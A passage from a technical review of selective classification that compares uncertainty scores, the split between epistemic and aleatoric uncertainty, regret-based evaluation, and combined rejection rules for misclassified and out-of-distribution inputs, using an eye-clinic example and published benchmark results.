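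The maximum logit and energy scores are good at separating mistakes from correct predictions when the overall level of the logits hardly varies between inputs. In a two-class network whose logits are always $a$ and $-a$, both scores give the same order as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). With more classes this agreement isn't guaranteed, so one has to check on labelled data how well the scores separate mistakes from correct predictions.

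*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* found that calibration can also improve the ranking if it uses the network's features as well as its confidence.

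## Whether the test is fair to measures of epistemic uncertainty

Epistemic scores are meant to measure only what the model has yet to learn about an input. Many errors on in-distribution data come from label noise instead. A score that correctly ignores this noise leaves those errors in the kept set, so perhaps a good epistemic score should produce a flat accuracy-rejection curve.

A model trained on a million tosses of a fair coin will still get half of future tosses wrong. Its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, though, because it has estimated the probability of heads to within about 0.001 and more tosses would barely improve that estimate. The eye clinic has the same problem if its faint lesions turn out to be disease only 70% of the time, because more examples won't prevent mistakes on the other 30%.

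This is a sound objection to testing an ideal epistemic score on errors, but the evidence gives much less support for exempting the scores that people actually compute.

### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The most common way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty uses entropy. An ensemble has $M$ members, member $m$ gives the class probabilities $p_m$, and their average is $\bar p$. With $H$ for entropy,

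$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is high when each member spreads its probability across the classes, and the epistemic part is high when the members' predictions differ. The table shows both parts for an example with two members and two classes.

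| Probability of disease from each member | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

Total uncertainty is the same for the first two photographs, although more training data would probably help only with the second. Epistemic uncertainty is the same for the first and third, so a clinic that rejects predictions by their epistemic score can't tell those two apart, even though one prediction has an even chance of being right and the other should be right nine times out of ten.

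The estimate of epistemic uncertainty can be zero even when the ensemble is wrong, because its members may all have learned the same mistake and therefore agree. Paplhám and colleagues report that Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argued in a 2026 position paper that methods of this kind capture only part of the variation between trained models and none of their shared bias.

### Who expects the curve to rise

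In *CreINNs*, Wang, Shariatmadar and colleagues (2024) expect the accuracy-rejection curve to rise for all three measures, total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The weights in their networks are intervals instead of single numbers, and the networks output a lowest and a highest probability for each class. If the probability of pneumonia lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the epistemic uncertainty is the width of the interval, 0.3. The aleatoric uncertainty is the smallest chance of error that the interval allows for the more likely of the two answers, also 0.3, and the total is their sum, 0.6. With more than two classes, the total uncertainty is the highest entropy that fits the intervals, the aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and the epistemic uncertainty is the difference.

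They trained each model 15 times on CIFAR-10 and on chest X-rays, and rejected test images by each measure in turn. These are the areas under the accuracy-rejection curve for two kinds of ensemble:

| | Accuracy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, interval networks | 87.3% | 0.969 | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 85.2% | 0.966 | 0.962 | 0.966 |
| X-rays, interval networks | 88.2% | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.960 |
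| X-rays, deep ensemble | 87.9% | 0.955 | 0.948 | 0.954 |

A random score would have an area about equal to the accuracy, so the epistemic scores clearly detected many errors, though they had the smallest area in every row. Wang and colleagues take the rising curves as evidence that the estimates are valid. They criticize some Bayesian networks because accuracy fell once the rejection rate passed about 85%. That is a fair criticism of a total uncertainty score, but it isn't enough to fault an epistemic one, because the remaining errors could be ones that no model would avoid.

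Other work doesn't require every valid measure to produce a good accuracy-rejection curve. DDU uses softmax entropy for ambiguous inputs, and the probly benchmark rejected inputs by total uncertainty. Neither choice would make sense under that requirement.

### Regret

A fairer test of an epistemic score would count only the errors that a better model could avoid. Paplhám and colleagues do this with the regret, which is the expected loss of the model's prediction minus that of the best possible prediction for the same input:

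$$\underbrace{T^*(x)}_{\text{conditional risk}} = \underbrace{A^*(x)}_{\text{best possible risk}} + \underbrace{E^*(x)}_{\text{regret}}$$

The stars mark true values, not a model's estimates. For the coin, $A^*$ is 0.5 and $E^*$ is zero if the loss counts errors. For a Bayesian model under log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class), the epistemic part of the entropy split is exactly the regret expected under the model's posterior, so it makes sense to check that estimate against the actual regret.

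The regret depends on the loss. Suppose 90% of the eyes that produce a certain kind of photograph are healthy, and the network gives "healthy" a probability of 0.55. Its log-loss regret is 0.29, because 0.55 is a poor estimate of 0.9. If the loss only counts errors, the regret is zero, because "healthy" is still the best answer.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) makes the same split for models that predict a number, and its formulas show that an "epistemic" measure may still depend on the noise. Suppose two ensemble members predict means of −1 and +1 with the same noise variance. The squared-error measure is 2 whatever the variance is, but the logarithmic measure falls from 1 to 0.5 when the variance rises from 1 to 2, although the predicted means are the same. When the researchers raised the noise in a simulation,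 all the squared-error versions stayed the same and most of the others fell.

A regret-coverage curve is like a risk-coverage curve, but it plots average regret instead of error rate. At each level of coverage, it shows the average regret of the predictions with the lowest uncertainty scores. The area under the curve can also be normalised so that it is 0 for a ranking by the true regret and 1 for a random ranking.

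The two curves can disagree. Suppose, for example, that the clinic has 1,000 patients of three kinds. The network was trained on too few examples of very short-sighted eyes, but the best possible classifier would classify all of them correctly.

| Kind of photograph | Patients | Errors | Avoidable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 7 | 0 |
| Faint lesion | 200 | 60 | 0 |
| Very short-sighted eye | 100 | 5 | 5 |

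Accuracy is 92.8% without referrals. If the clinic refers the 100 patients with the highest conditional risk, it picks half of the patients with faint lesions. Accuracy on the rest rises to 95.3%, but all five avoidable errors remain. If it refers the 100 with the highest regret instead, it picks the short-sighted patients and no avoidable errors remain, but accuracy on the rest falls to 92.6%, even though the score measures regret perfectly.

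Which referral is better depends on what the doctor can do. A doctor who sees only the same photographs, and reads them as well as anyone could, would still get 30 of the 100 faint lesions wrong. Referring the faint lesions to this doctor would leave the total at 72 errors, while referring the short-sighted patients would cut it to 67. If the doctor can order a scan that settles the diagnosis, the label noise is no longer irreducible, and referring the faint lesions cuts the total to 42.

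### Limits on both risk and regret

A clinic might want to keep as many predictions as possible while holding both the error rate and the regret below set limits. Paplhám and colleagues prove that the best score for this is a weighted sum,

$$s(x) = (1-\lambda)A^*(x) + \lambda E^*(x), \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} \le \lambda \le 1$$

At $\lambda = 1/2$ the two parts count equally, and the score ranks inputs by conditional risk, as the accuracy-rejection curve requires. At $\lambda = 1$ only the regret counts. The same family of scores is optimal if the clinic fixes the coverage and minimises either the risk or the regret while limiting the other.

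The proof puts a price on each limit. Let $a$ be the price of a unit of risk and $b$ the price of a unit of regret. Keeping an input then costs

$$a\,(A^* + E^*) + b\,E^* = a\,A^* + (a+b)\,E^*$$

and the best system keeps every input whose cost is below a threshold. Dividing by $2a+b$ makes the weights add up to one. The regret never gets less weight than the noise, because it's part of the risk and so counts towards both limits. In the clinic's example, a faint lesion costs $0.3a$ and a short-sighted eye costs $0.05(a+b)$ on average. The short-sighted patients go to the doctor first only if $b$ is more than five times $a$.

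The theorem assumes that exact ties are negligible. But when the loss counts errors, the regret is zero wherever the network picks the best class, so ties are common and the best rule may have to choose among the tied inputs at random.

It also assumes that the true parts are known. The weighted sum helps very little with real estimates. Paplhám and colleagues measured how far each method fell short of the best achievable combinations of coverage, risk and regret. On all but one dataset, the best weighting of a method's two estimates closed only 3 to 9% (median over methods) of the gap left by its best single estimate. The exception was a small dataset on which the ranking of methods by regret changed completely between training runs.

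### Fourteen methods on images with many labels

Calculating regret requires the true class probabilities, which ordinary datasets don't contain. Paplhám and colleagues used images that many people had labelled, and treated the share of people who chose each class as its true probability. They used CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, eight smaller datasets from fields such as microscopy and plankton research, and a set of face photographs with guesses of each person's age.

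Regret fell as the training set grew, as epistemic uncertainty should. A network trained on 2,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images had an average log-loss regret of 2.19, compared with 0.59 for one trained on 10,000.

They then ranked fourteen methods by how well their epistemic scores did on each task, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. These are the correlations with the ranking by log-loss regret on CIFAR-10H:

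| Task | Correlation with the regret ranking |
|---|---|
| Near-OOD detection | 0.18 |
| Far-OOD detection | 0.04 |
| Choosing which images to label next | 0.18 |
| Selective prediction under log loss | 0.96 |
| The regret task itself, with another training run | 0.93 |

The last row shows that the low correlations don't come from unstable training. But with only fourteen methods, any correlation below 0.53 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so a moderate link between regret and OOD detection is still possible. On the face photographs, the correlations reached 0.64 for near-OOD inputs and 0.47 for far-OOD inputs.

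An accuracy-rejection curve counts errors, not log loss. When Paplhám and colleagues counted errors for both selective prediction and regret, the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.95, so the fairness objection hardly matters on CIFAR-10H. About 69% of the typical network's log-loss risk was regret, and the images with the highest risk nearly always had the highest regret.

OOD detection ranks the individual methods differently, as the results below show. The areas are normalised and use log loss, so lower is better, and a random uncertainty score has an area of 1.

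| Method | Near-OOD AUROC | Risk, epistemic score | Regret, epistemic score | Regret, total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.861 | 0.058 | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.288 | 0.246 | 0.216 |
| SNGP | 0.816 | 0.481 | 0.370 | 0.338 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.479 | 0.438 | 0.438 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.872 | 0.506 | 0.476 | 0.466 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 0.495 | 0.478 | 0.450 |
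| Monte Carlo dropout (10% of units off) | 0.834 | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.501 |
| Posterior network | 0.837 | 0.602 | 0.576 | 0.554 |
| Natural posterior network | 0.256 | 1.716 | 1.858 | 0.468 |

SWAG samples networks around an average of weights from late in training, and the natural posterior network is a later method related to the posterior network. Of the fourteen methods, the deep ensemble ranked first at near-OOD detection but only eighth at finding regret. SNGP ranked twelfth at near-OOD detection and third at finding regret.

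There are two reasons to be cautious about the evidential network's lead. Normalising removes the effect of how much regret a model has, and this network had by far the most. Before normalisation its area was 0.81, the worst of all fourteen, against 0.11 for SWAG. It also fell to thirteenth place when the researchers measured regret by the squared distance between probabilities instead of log loss.

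The last two columns are the strongest evidence against blaming a poor accuracy-rejection curve on the test. The regret task is meant to reward epistemic scores, yet no method's epistemic score beat its own total score there. When the loss counted errors, the differences were often large. The deep ensemble's normalised regret area was 0.347 with the epistemic score and 0.066 with the total score, and for Monte Carlo dropout the areas were 0.868 and 0.100. The formula is probably part of the reason, because under that loss the epistemic estimate is zero whenever all the sampled networks choose the same class, which leaves many predictions tied.

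### Where the objection holds

The objection becomes stronger as models improve. A network close to the best possible predictor has little regret left, so most of its remaining errors come from noise. Paplhám and colleagues produced this effect by training on the full distribution of human labels for each image instead of a single label. On the five smaller datasets where the rankings were stable between runs, this lowered the median share of regret in the risk from 59% to 37%.

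The clearest case is Treeversity#6, a set of plant photographs that several people had sorted into six classes. After training on the full spread of labels, only 23% of the risk was regret, and the correlation between the rankings by regret and by selective prediction was just 0.25. With one label per image it had been 0.98. Some of the scores did just what the objection predicts. These normalised areas count errors:

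| Epistemic score on Treeversity#6 | Risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior network | 0.299 | 0.467 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.652 | 0.352 |
| Evidential network | 1.130 | 0.573 |
| DDU | 1.235 | 0.671 |

The scores from the evidential network and DDU were worse than random at finding errors but clearly better than random at finding avoidable errors. Judged only by their accuracy-rejection curves, both scores would have seemed useless. The posterior network was the best of fifteen methods at finding errors, but third at finding avoidable ones.

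DDU's result here doesn't show that it measures regret well in general. Across all eight smaller datasets, it had the highest average OOD AUROC, 0.921, but its average log-loss regret area was 0.949, barely better than random.

### How far to trust the regret results

The human labels only approximate the truth. With 50 labels per image, the standard error of a class share near one half is about seven percentage points, and it's larger on datasets with fewer labels per image. Labelers can also make the same mistake. If most doctors miss the same faint lesion, a network that detects it will appear to have higher regret than one that misses it.

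Regret as Paplhám and colleagues measure it also includes more than the error that more data could reduce. It includes errors from a network that is too simple or that training left short of its best solution, and they don't separate these. They used one network architecture per dataset and mostly three training runs. On three of the eight smaller datasets, the rankings by regret in different runs didn't agree well enough to rule out chance. The evidence for a real difference between regret and ordinary selective prediction therefore comes largely from Treeversity#6.

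Another common test of epistemic scores is their correlation with aleatoric estimates, but the same data show that a high correlation does not prove that a method has failed to separate the two. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared nineteen methods, found rank correlations of at least 0.78 between the two estimates, and concluded that they captured the same thing. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities can be strongly correlated too, because networks often do worst on images that people also find ambiguous. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the true noise and the true regret was 0.87 under log loss.

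### Which curve to ask for

Mucsányi and colleagues also found that different scores specialise in different tasks, including OOD detection, selective prediction and estimating label noise. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* for choosing the measure to suit the task, which would make the name of a score less important than the decision it is used for.

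| What the score is for | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Withholding predictions that are likely to be wrong | An accuracy-rejection curve that rises well above chance |
| Finding errors that a better model, or an expert with the same input, would avoid | A regret-coverage curve on inputs with repeated labels |
| Keeping both risk and regret within limits | Both curves |
| Detecting inputs from another distribution | OOD AUROC on the kinds of foreign input that are likely to occur |
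| Choosing which inputs to label next | The accuracy of the model after retraining |

The last row needs its own test because even the true regret is a poor guide to what to label. When Paplhám and colleagues chose images by their true regret, accuracy on the smaller datasets was typically about the same as with random choices, or 4% lower if each image came with a single label. Choosing by true regret did help on the face photographs. An image with high regret may be so unusual that training on it does little to improve predictions for other images.

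A paper that recommends an epistemic score for deciding which diagnoses to withhold has to show that using the score raises accuracy on the diagnoses the clinic keeps. It can't excuse a flat accuracy-rejection curve by arguing that the remaining errors are as unpredictable as coin tosses, because the clinic wants to withhold those cases too. If the paper claims only that the score measures what the model has yet to learn, a flat curve doesn't refute it. But a random score also produces a flat curve, so the paper needs repeated labels for each case to show that the errors left in the kept set were unavoidable. Without such labels, the clinic has no reason to prefer the epistemic score to total uncertainty or the plain MSP.

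## Testing on familiar and foreign inputs together

A clinic that expects photographs of diseases unknown to its classifier can add some to its test set and draw one accuracy-rejection curve over everything. The classifier gets every such photograph wrong, so each one the system keeps counts as an error. The rest of the procedure is unchanged.

### One curve over both kinds of input

The fifteen photographs from the earlier comparison consist of eight familiar ones the model predicted correctly, two familiar ones it got wrong, and five foreign ones. Score A ranks the foreign photographs as most uncertain but the two familiar errors as least uncertain. Score B ranks the two familiar errors as most uncertain and the foreign photographs in the middle.

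| Rejected, out of 15 | Accuracy with score A | Accuracy with score B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 2 | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 50% |
| 8 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| 10 | 60% | 100% |

The curves cross at eight rejections. A clinic whose doctors can see a third of the patients should choose score A, and one whose doctors can see two thirds should choose score B. The area under the mixed curve is 0.55 for score A and 0.74 for score B, so a clinic that compared only the areas would choose score B even if its doctors could see only a third of the patients.

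The mixed curve also depends on how many foreign inputs the test set contains. Let $\pi$ be their share. At a given threshold, let $\phi$ be the fraction of familiar inputs that the system keeps, $\rho$ the fraction of foreign inputs that it keeps, and $A$ the accuracy on the familiar ones it keeps. Then

$$\text{mixed accuracy} = \frac{(1-\pi)\,\phi A}{(1-\pi)\,\phi + \pi\rho} \qquad\qquad \text{rejection rate} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\phi - \pi\rho$$

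None of $\phi$, $\rho$ and $A$ depends on $\pi$, so the clinic can measure them once and draw the curve for any share it thinks likely. The next table shows this for scores A and B, with the same ten familiar photographs and a varying number of foreign ones.

| Foreign photographs per ten familiar | Accuracy without rejection | Where score A is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.7% | Nowhere |
| 5 | 53.3% | From 3 to 7 rejections out of 15 |
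| 20 | 26.7% | From 3 to 22 rejections out of 30 |

A test set with many foreign inputs therefore favours scores that detect them, even if such inputs will be rare in the clinic. Standard benchmarks often have this problem. In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc and colleagues call the share of foreign images in their benchmark data unrealistically high, at more than half in some cases.

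A high share $\pi$ of foreign inputs can also make a curve look better than it is. If a score ranks all the foreign inputs first, the curve climbs steeply until it reaches the classifier's ordinary accuracy on familiar data, at a rejection rate of $\pi$. Only the part of the curve to the right of that point shows how well the score ranks familiar patients.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) found similar crossings with real networks in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*. They trained classifiers on 200 ImageNet classes and varied both the share of foreign images and the penalty for accepting one. The MSP did best when errors on familiar images made up most of the risk, and other scores matched or overtook it as foreign images contributed more. The energy score overtook the MSP only on foreign images that looked very different from the training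 data. On foreign images that looked similar to the training data, the energy score was worse at every share they tried.

### The best score for a mixture

Earlier sections identified two ideal scores, the conditional risk $r(x)$ for rejecting familiar errors and the likelihood ratio $g(x)$ for finding foreign inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that the best score for a mixture is a weighted sum of the two. Their proof compares the cost of keeping an input with the cost of rejecting it, using three prices:

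- $\varepsilon_1$ for rejecting a familiar input
- $\varepsilon_2$ for keeping a foreign input
- $\varepsilon_3$ for rejecting a foreign input

A wrong prediction on a familiar input costs 1. Keeping input $x$ then has an expected cost proportional to

$$\pi\, p_{\text{ood}}(x)\,\varepsilon_2 + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{id}}(x)\, r(x)$$

and rejecting it has an expected cost proportional to

$$\pi\, p_{\text{ood}}(x)\,\varepsilon_3 + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{id}}(x)\,\varepsilon_1$$

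The system should reject when keeping costs more. Dividing both expressions by $(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{id}}(x)$ and rearranging gives the rule

$$\text{reject if}\quad r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\; g(x) > \varepsilon_1$$

The constant in front of $g(x)$ is the extra penalty for keeping a foreign input instead of rejecting it, multiplied by the odds that an input is foreign. If we expect no foreign inputs, the constant is zero and the rule becomes Chow's.

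In the earlier example with three kinds of photographs, faint lesions had a conditional risk of 0.40 and a likelihood ratio of 0.5, while hazy photographs had a conditional risk of 0.05 and a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose keeping a foreign photograph is as bad as a wrong diagnosis, and referring one does no harm. Hazy photographs then score higher than faint lesions when the constant is above 0.047, which happens when more than about 4.5% of patients have an unknown disease. If keeping a foreign photograph is ten times as bad as a wrong diagnosis, hazy photographs score higher when more than about 0.5% of patients have an unknown disease.

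On a mixed accuracy-rejection curve, referring a foreign patient uses up as much of the rejection rate as referring a familiar one. This corresponds to setting $\varepsilon_3 = \varepsilon_1$, so the constant changes with the threshold. A single ranking is still best along the whole curve, namely the overall chance that a kept prediction is wrong:

$$\frac{r(x) + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)}{1 + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)}$$

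| Share of foreign patients | Clear | Faint lesion | Hazy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 40.6% | 18.3% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 43.2% | 49.7% |

The clinic should refer faint lesions first when 2% of patients are foreign, but hazy photographs first when 10% are. A score therefore can't produce the best mixed curve in both cases unless it is adjusted for the share of foreign patients.

A clinic may not know what share of its inputs will be foreign, or may not want to set penalties for mistakes. It can instead decide to keep at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones, and then minimise the error rate on the familiar inputs it keeps. Franc and colleagues show that the best score for this is again a weighted sum of $r(x)$ and $g(x)$, with a weight that depends on the two limits.

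In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues give an explicit weight for a related problem. The system must keep at least a fraction $\phi_{\min}$ of familiar inputs. Subject to that, it minimises $(1-\alpha)$ times the error rate on the familiar inputs it keeps plus $\alpha$ times the fraction of foreign inputs it keeps. The weight on $g(x)$ is then

$$\frac{\alpha\,\phi_{\min}}{1-\alpha}$$

This formula omits the share of foreign inputs. The paper presents this as an advantage because the share is usually unknown, but choosing $\alpha$ has much the same effect as assuming a share. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the value in the paper's main experiments, and $\phi_{\min} = 0.9$, the weight is 0.9. In the version with penalties, if keeping a foreign input carries an extra penalty of 1, that weight would be right if 47% of all inputs were foreign. A clinic that expects 5% would need an $\alpha$ of about 0.06.

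### Opposite rankings from AUROC and OSCR

Franc and colleagues tested the theorem on the artificial three-class problem described earlier, in which a quarter of the inputs were foreign. Besides the two ideal scores, they compared a fixed mixture, $r(x) + 0.2\,g(x)$, and a system that adjusts the weight to suit the target. The last column gives the error rate on the kept familiar inputs when a system must keep at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones.

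| Score | OOD AUROC | OSCR | Error rate at the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 0.88 | 0.82 | 15.7% |
| Fixed mixture | 0.86 | 0.83 | 14.3% |
| Conditional risk | 0.76 | 0.86 | Cannot meet the target |
| Adjustable weight | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.3% |

OOD AUROC and OSCR rank the first three scores in opposite orders. OSCR is the accuracy on the familiar inputs the system keeps, averaged over different rates of accepting foreign ones. It doesn't account for how many familiar inputs the system has to reject to reach those rates. The conditional risk has the best OSCR of the three, but no threshold on it meets both limits. The fixed mixture is second by both measures and the best of the three at the target.

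On real images, where the ideal scores are unknown, combining two available scores gave smaller gains. The researchers added the MSP to a nearest-neighbour distance for a CIFAR-10 classifier and kept 80% of familiar images. The error rate on the kept images was 0.65%, compared with 0.68% using the MSP alone and 0.67% using the distance alone. The combination matched the distance's OOD AUROC with CIFAR-100 as the foreign data (0.896, compared with 0.871 for the MSP). It also matched the MSP's OSCR, which was better than the distance's.

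### SIRC

SIRC, the method that Xia and Bouganis propose, starts from the MSP and raises the uncertainty of inputs whose features look unusual. It takes a second confidence score $v(x)$, which should be lower for foreign inputs, and computes

$$u(x) = \big(1 - \text{MSP}(x)\big)\left(1 + e^{-b\,(v(x) - a)}\right)$$

The second score can be the sum of the absolute feature values, which tends to be smaller for foreign images. It can also be the negative of the "residual", which is the size of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data. The constants come from familiar data alone, with $a$ set to three standard deviations below the mean of $v$ and $b$ set to one divided by the standard deviation.

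| Photograph | MSP | $v$, in standard deviations from the mean | Multiplier | SIRC uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary features | 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous, ordinary features | 0.60 | 0 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Strange features | 0.95 | −6 | 21 | 1.05 |
| Strange features, near-certain prediction | 0.9999 | −6 | 21 | 0.002 |

Most familiar photographs have a multiplier close to 1, so SIRC barely changes their order. Multiplying works poorly when the network is almost certain about a foreign image, as in the last row, because even a large multiplier leaves the uncertainty low. A sum of the two scores could still reject the image, which is one reason SIRC differs from the best rule.

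Xia and Bouganis report how many errors on familiar images and how many foreign images the system accepts when it keeps 95% of the correct predictions. The figures are averages over five ResNet-50 networks, and the foreign column is also averaged over nine datasets. ViM is an OOD detection method that adds the residual to the energy score.

| Score | Familiar errors kept | Foreign images kept |
|---|---|---|
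| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Entropy | 54.1% | 38.2% |
| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52.1% | 35.0% |
| SIRC (entropy and residual) | 54.0% | 30.1% |

SIRC with the MSP accepts slightly fewer foreign images than energy does, and no more errors on familiar images than the MSP alone. It also does little harm when the second score is useless. The residual did worse than guessing on frames from colonoscopy videos, but adding it through SIRC raised the share of these foreign images accepted by less than one percentage point. ViM accepted about 30 percentage points more of them than energy alone did.

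### The plug-in rule

In *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) derive the same kind of weighted sum as Franc and colleagues, but with a limit on the fraction of all inputs that the system may reject. They then replace the unknown quantities with existing scores, using the MSP for the true probability of the most likely class and an OOD score $s(x)$ for $p_{\text{id}}(x)/p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. The uncertainty is then a weighted sum of $1 - \text{MSP}(x)$ and $1/s(x)$.

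If both estimates are accurate, the rule is close to optimal. But an ordinary OOD score only has to rank inputs, while the sum also depends on the score's actual values.

The researchers tested the rule on mixed test sets, half ImageNet and half foreign images. Keeping a foreign image counted three times as much as keeping a misclassified ImageNet image. The table gives the area under the resulting risk-coverage curve for four of the eight foreign datasets, where a smaller area is better.

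| Rule | Scenes (Places) | Faces (CelebA) | Textures | ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.227 | 0.241 | 0.220 | 0.325 |
| SIRC with residual | 0.211 | 0.178 | 0.219 | 0.327 |
| Plug-in with residual | 0.191 | 0.145 | 0.252 | 0.378 |
| SIRC with feature size | 0.222 | 0.248 | 0.226 | 0.313 |
| Plug-in with feature size | 0.261 | 0.337 | 0.270 | 0.333 |

With the residual as the second score, the plug-in rule beat both the MSP and SIRC on five of the eight datasets and lost to both on the other three. With feature size, it did worse than the MSP on all eight. SIRC gained less than the plug-in rule when the second score was informative but lost much less when it was not. A clinic that knows little about its foreign inputs therefore has good reason to prefer SIRC, even though the plug-in rule has a stronger theoretical justification.

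Better estimates of the likelihood ratio require some information about the foreign inputs. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from familiar data alone unless it makes assumptions about the distributions. Their own method, POSCOD, also uses unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is running:

1. Train the classifier on labelled familiar data as usual.
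2. Record a sample of real inputs, some familiar and some foreign, without labelling them.
3. Train a second model to tell the recorded inputs from the original training data.
4. Convert its output into an estimate of the likelihood ratio, correcting for the familiar inputs in the recording.
5. Add the estimate, multiplied by the weight given above, to one minus the MSP.

With ImageNet as the familiar data and a set of similar-looking foreign images, POSCOD reduced the area under the joint risk curve to 6.4%, compared with 17.5% for the MSP and 17.0% for the best SIRC variant built from standard scores. But half of the recorded images were foreign and came from the same dataset as the foreign test images, which gave POSCOD an advantage over the other methods.

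Narasimhan and colleagues trained a similar method on one kind of foreign image but tested it on five others. When the foreign training images came from a general collection of 300,000 pictures, the plug-in rule with feature size, which was trained without any foreign images, did better on four of the five. Training on last year's recordings would therefore help the clinic with recurring diseases and faults, but could make it worse at spotting new ones.

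### Two thresholds

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two scores separate. Its system accepts a prediction only if the input is familiar enough according to an OOD score and the prediction is reliable enough according to a confidence score, usually the MSP.

On the fifteen photographs, a threshold on score A removes the five foreign ones and a threshold on score B removes the two familiar errors, leaving only the eight correct predictions. In general, though, two separate limits are not the best rule. If the limits on the conditional risk and the weighted likelihood ratio are both 0.3, the system keeps an input with 0.29 on both, a total of 0.58, but rejects one with 0.31 on one and 0 on the other.

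Li and colleagues propose two measures for such systems. DS-F1 (DS stands for "double scoring") combines precision, the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified, with recall, the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly:

$$\text{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{correct predictions accepted}}{\text{all inputs accepted} + \text{all familiar inputs}}$$

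DS-F1 is the highest value that any pair of thresholds achieves. On the fifteen photographs it is 16/18, or 0.89, compared with at most 0.80 for score A alone and 0.70 for score B alone.

DS-AURC is an area under a risk-coverage curve. Risk is the share of accepted inputs that are either foreign or familiar but wrongly predicted, while coverage counts only familiar inputs. Many pairs of thresholds can give the same coverage, and DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk.

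One of their examples compares plain training with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes the labels to match. On CIFAR-100, CutMix raised accuracy from 77.3% to 77.8% and made it easier to detect handwritten digits as foreign, but it worsened the AURC on familiar images. The separate tests therefore gave no clear winner, whereas plain training scored better on both DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

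That verdict depends on the OOD score, which in this example compared the network's output probabilities with a typical pattern for each class. When the score was a nearest-neighbour distance instead, CutMix did better on four far-OOD datasets, with a DS-AURC of 0.312 against 0.335. It still did worse on near-OOD images, with 0.217 against 0.197. A joint measure gives one ranking for each combination of scores and foreign data, and these rankings can conflict, just as AUROC and OSCR do.

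With plain training on CIFAR-100, a second score helped much more on far-OOD images than on near-OOD ones:

| Rule | Near-OOD, area | Far-OOD, area | Near-OOD, F1 | Far-OOD, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 0.203 | 0.368 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| MSP and nearest neighbours | 0.197 | 0.335 | 67.7 | 58.3 |
| MSP and ViM | 0.198 | 0.321 | 67.5 | 58.9 |

The near-OOD and far-OOD columns are not comparable, because both measures depend on how many foreign images the test set contains.

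The two-score results also benefit from how Li and colleagues calculate them. They search for the best thresholds on the test set itself, and the search includes pairs that switch one of the scores off. DS-F1 and DS-AURC therefore cannot be worse than the single-score results, even if the second score is pure noise. When they paired the MSP with itself, which adds no information, the far-OOD area still fell slightly, from 0.3681 to 0.3676. Li and colleagues describe DS-AURC as an optimistic bound.

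In a fairer trial, the researchers tuned the thresholds in advance on CIFAR-100 validation images mixed with CIFAR-10 images. They then tested those thresholds on other CIFAR-100 images mixed with handwritten digits.

| Rule | F1, thresholds from validation data | F1, best thresholds on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Using two scores still worked best, but only by 1.1 points. Setting the thresholds on the wrong kind of foreign data reduced the two-score system's performance by 5.9 points, much more than the second score added. This was one small trial with one pair of foreign datasets, but it suggests that a clinic would gain more from collecting realistic foreign examples for setting its thresholds than from adding another score.

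### Known diseases under new conditions

Photographs from a new hospital may differ from the training data even though the patients have the same three conditions. There is no clear boundary here between familiar and foreign inputs, but a doctor who knows the diagnosis can still say whether the classifier's answer is correct.

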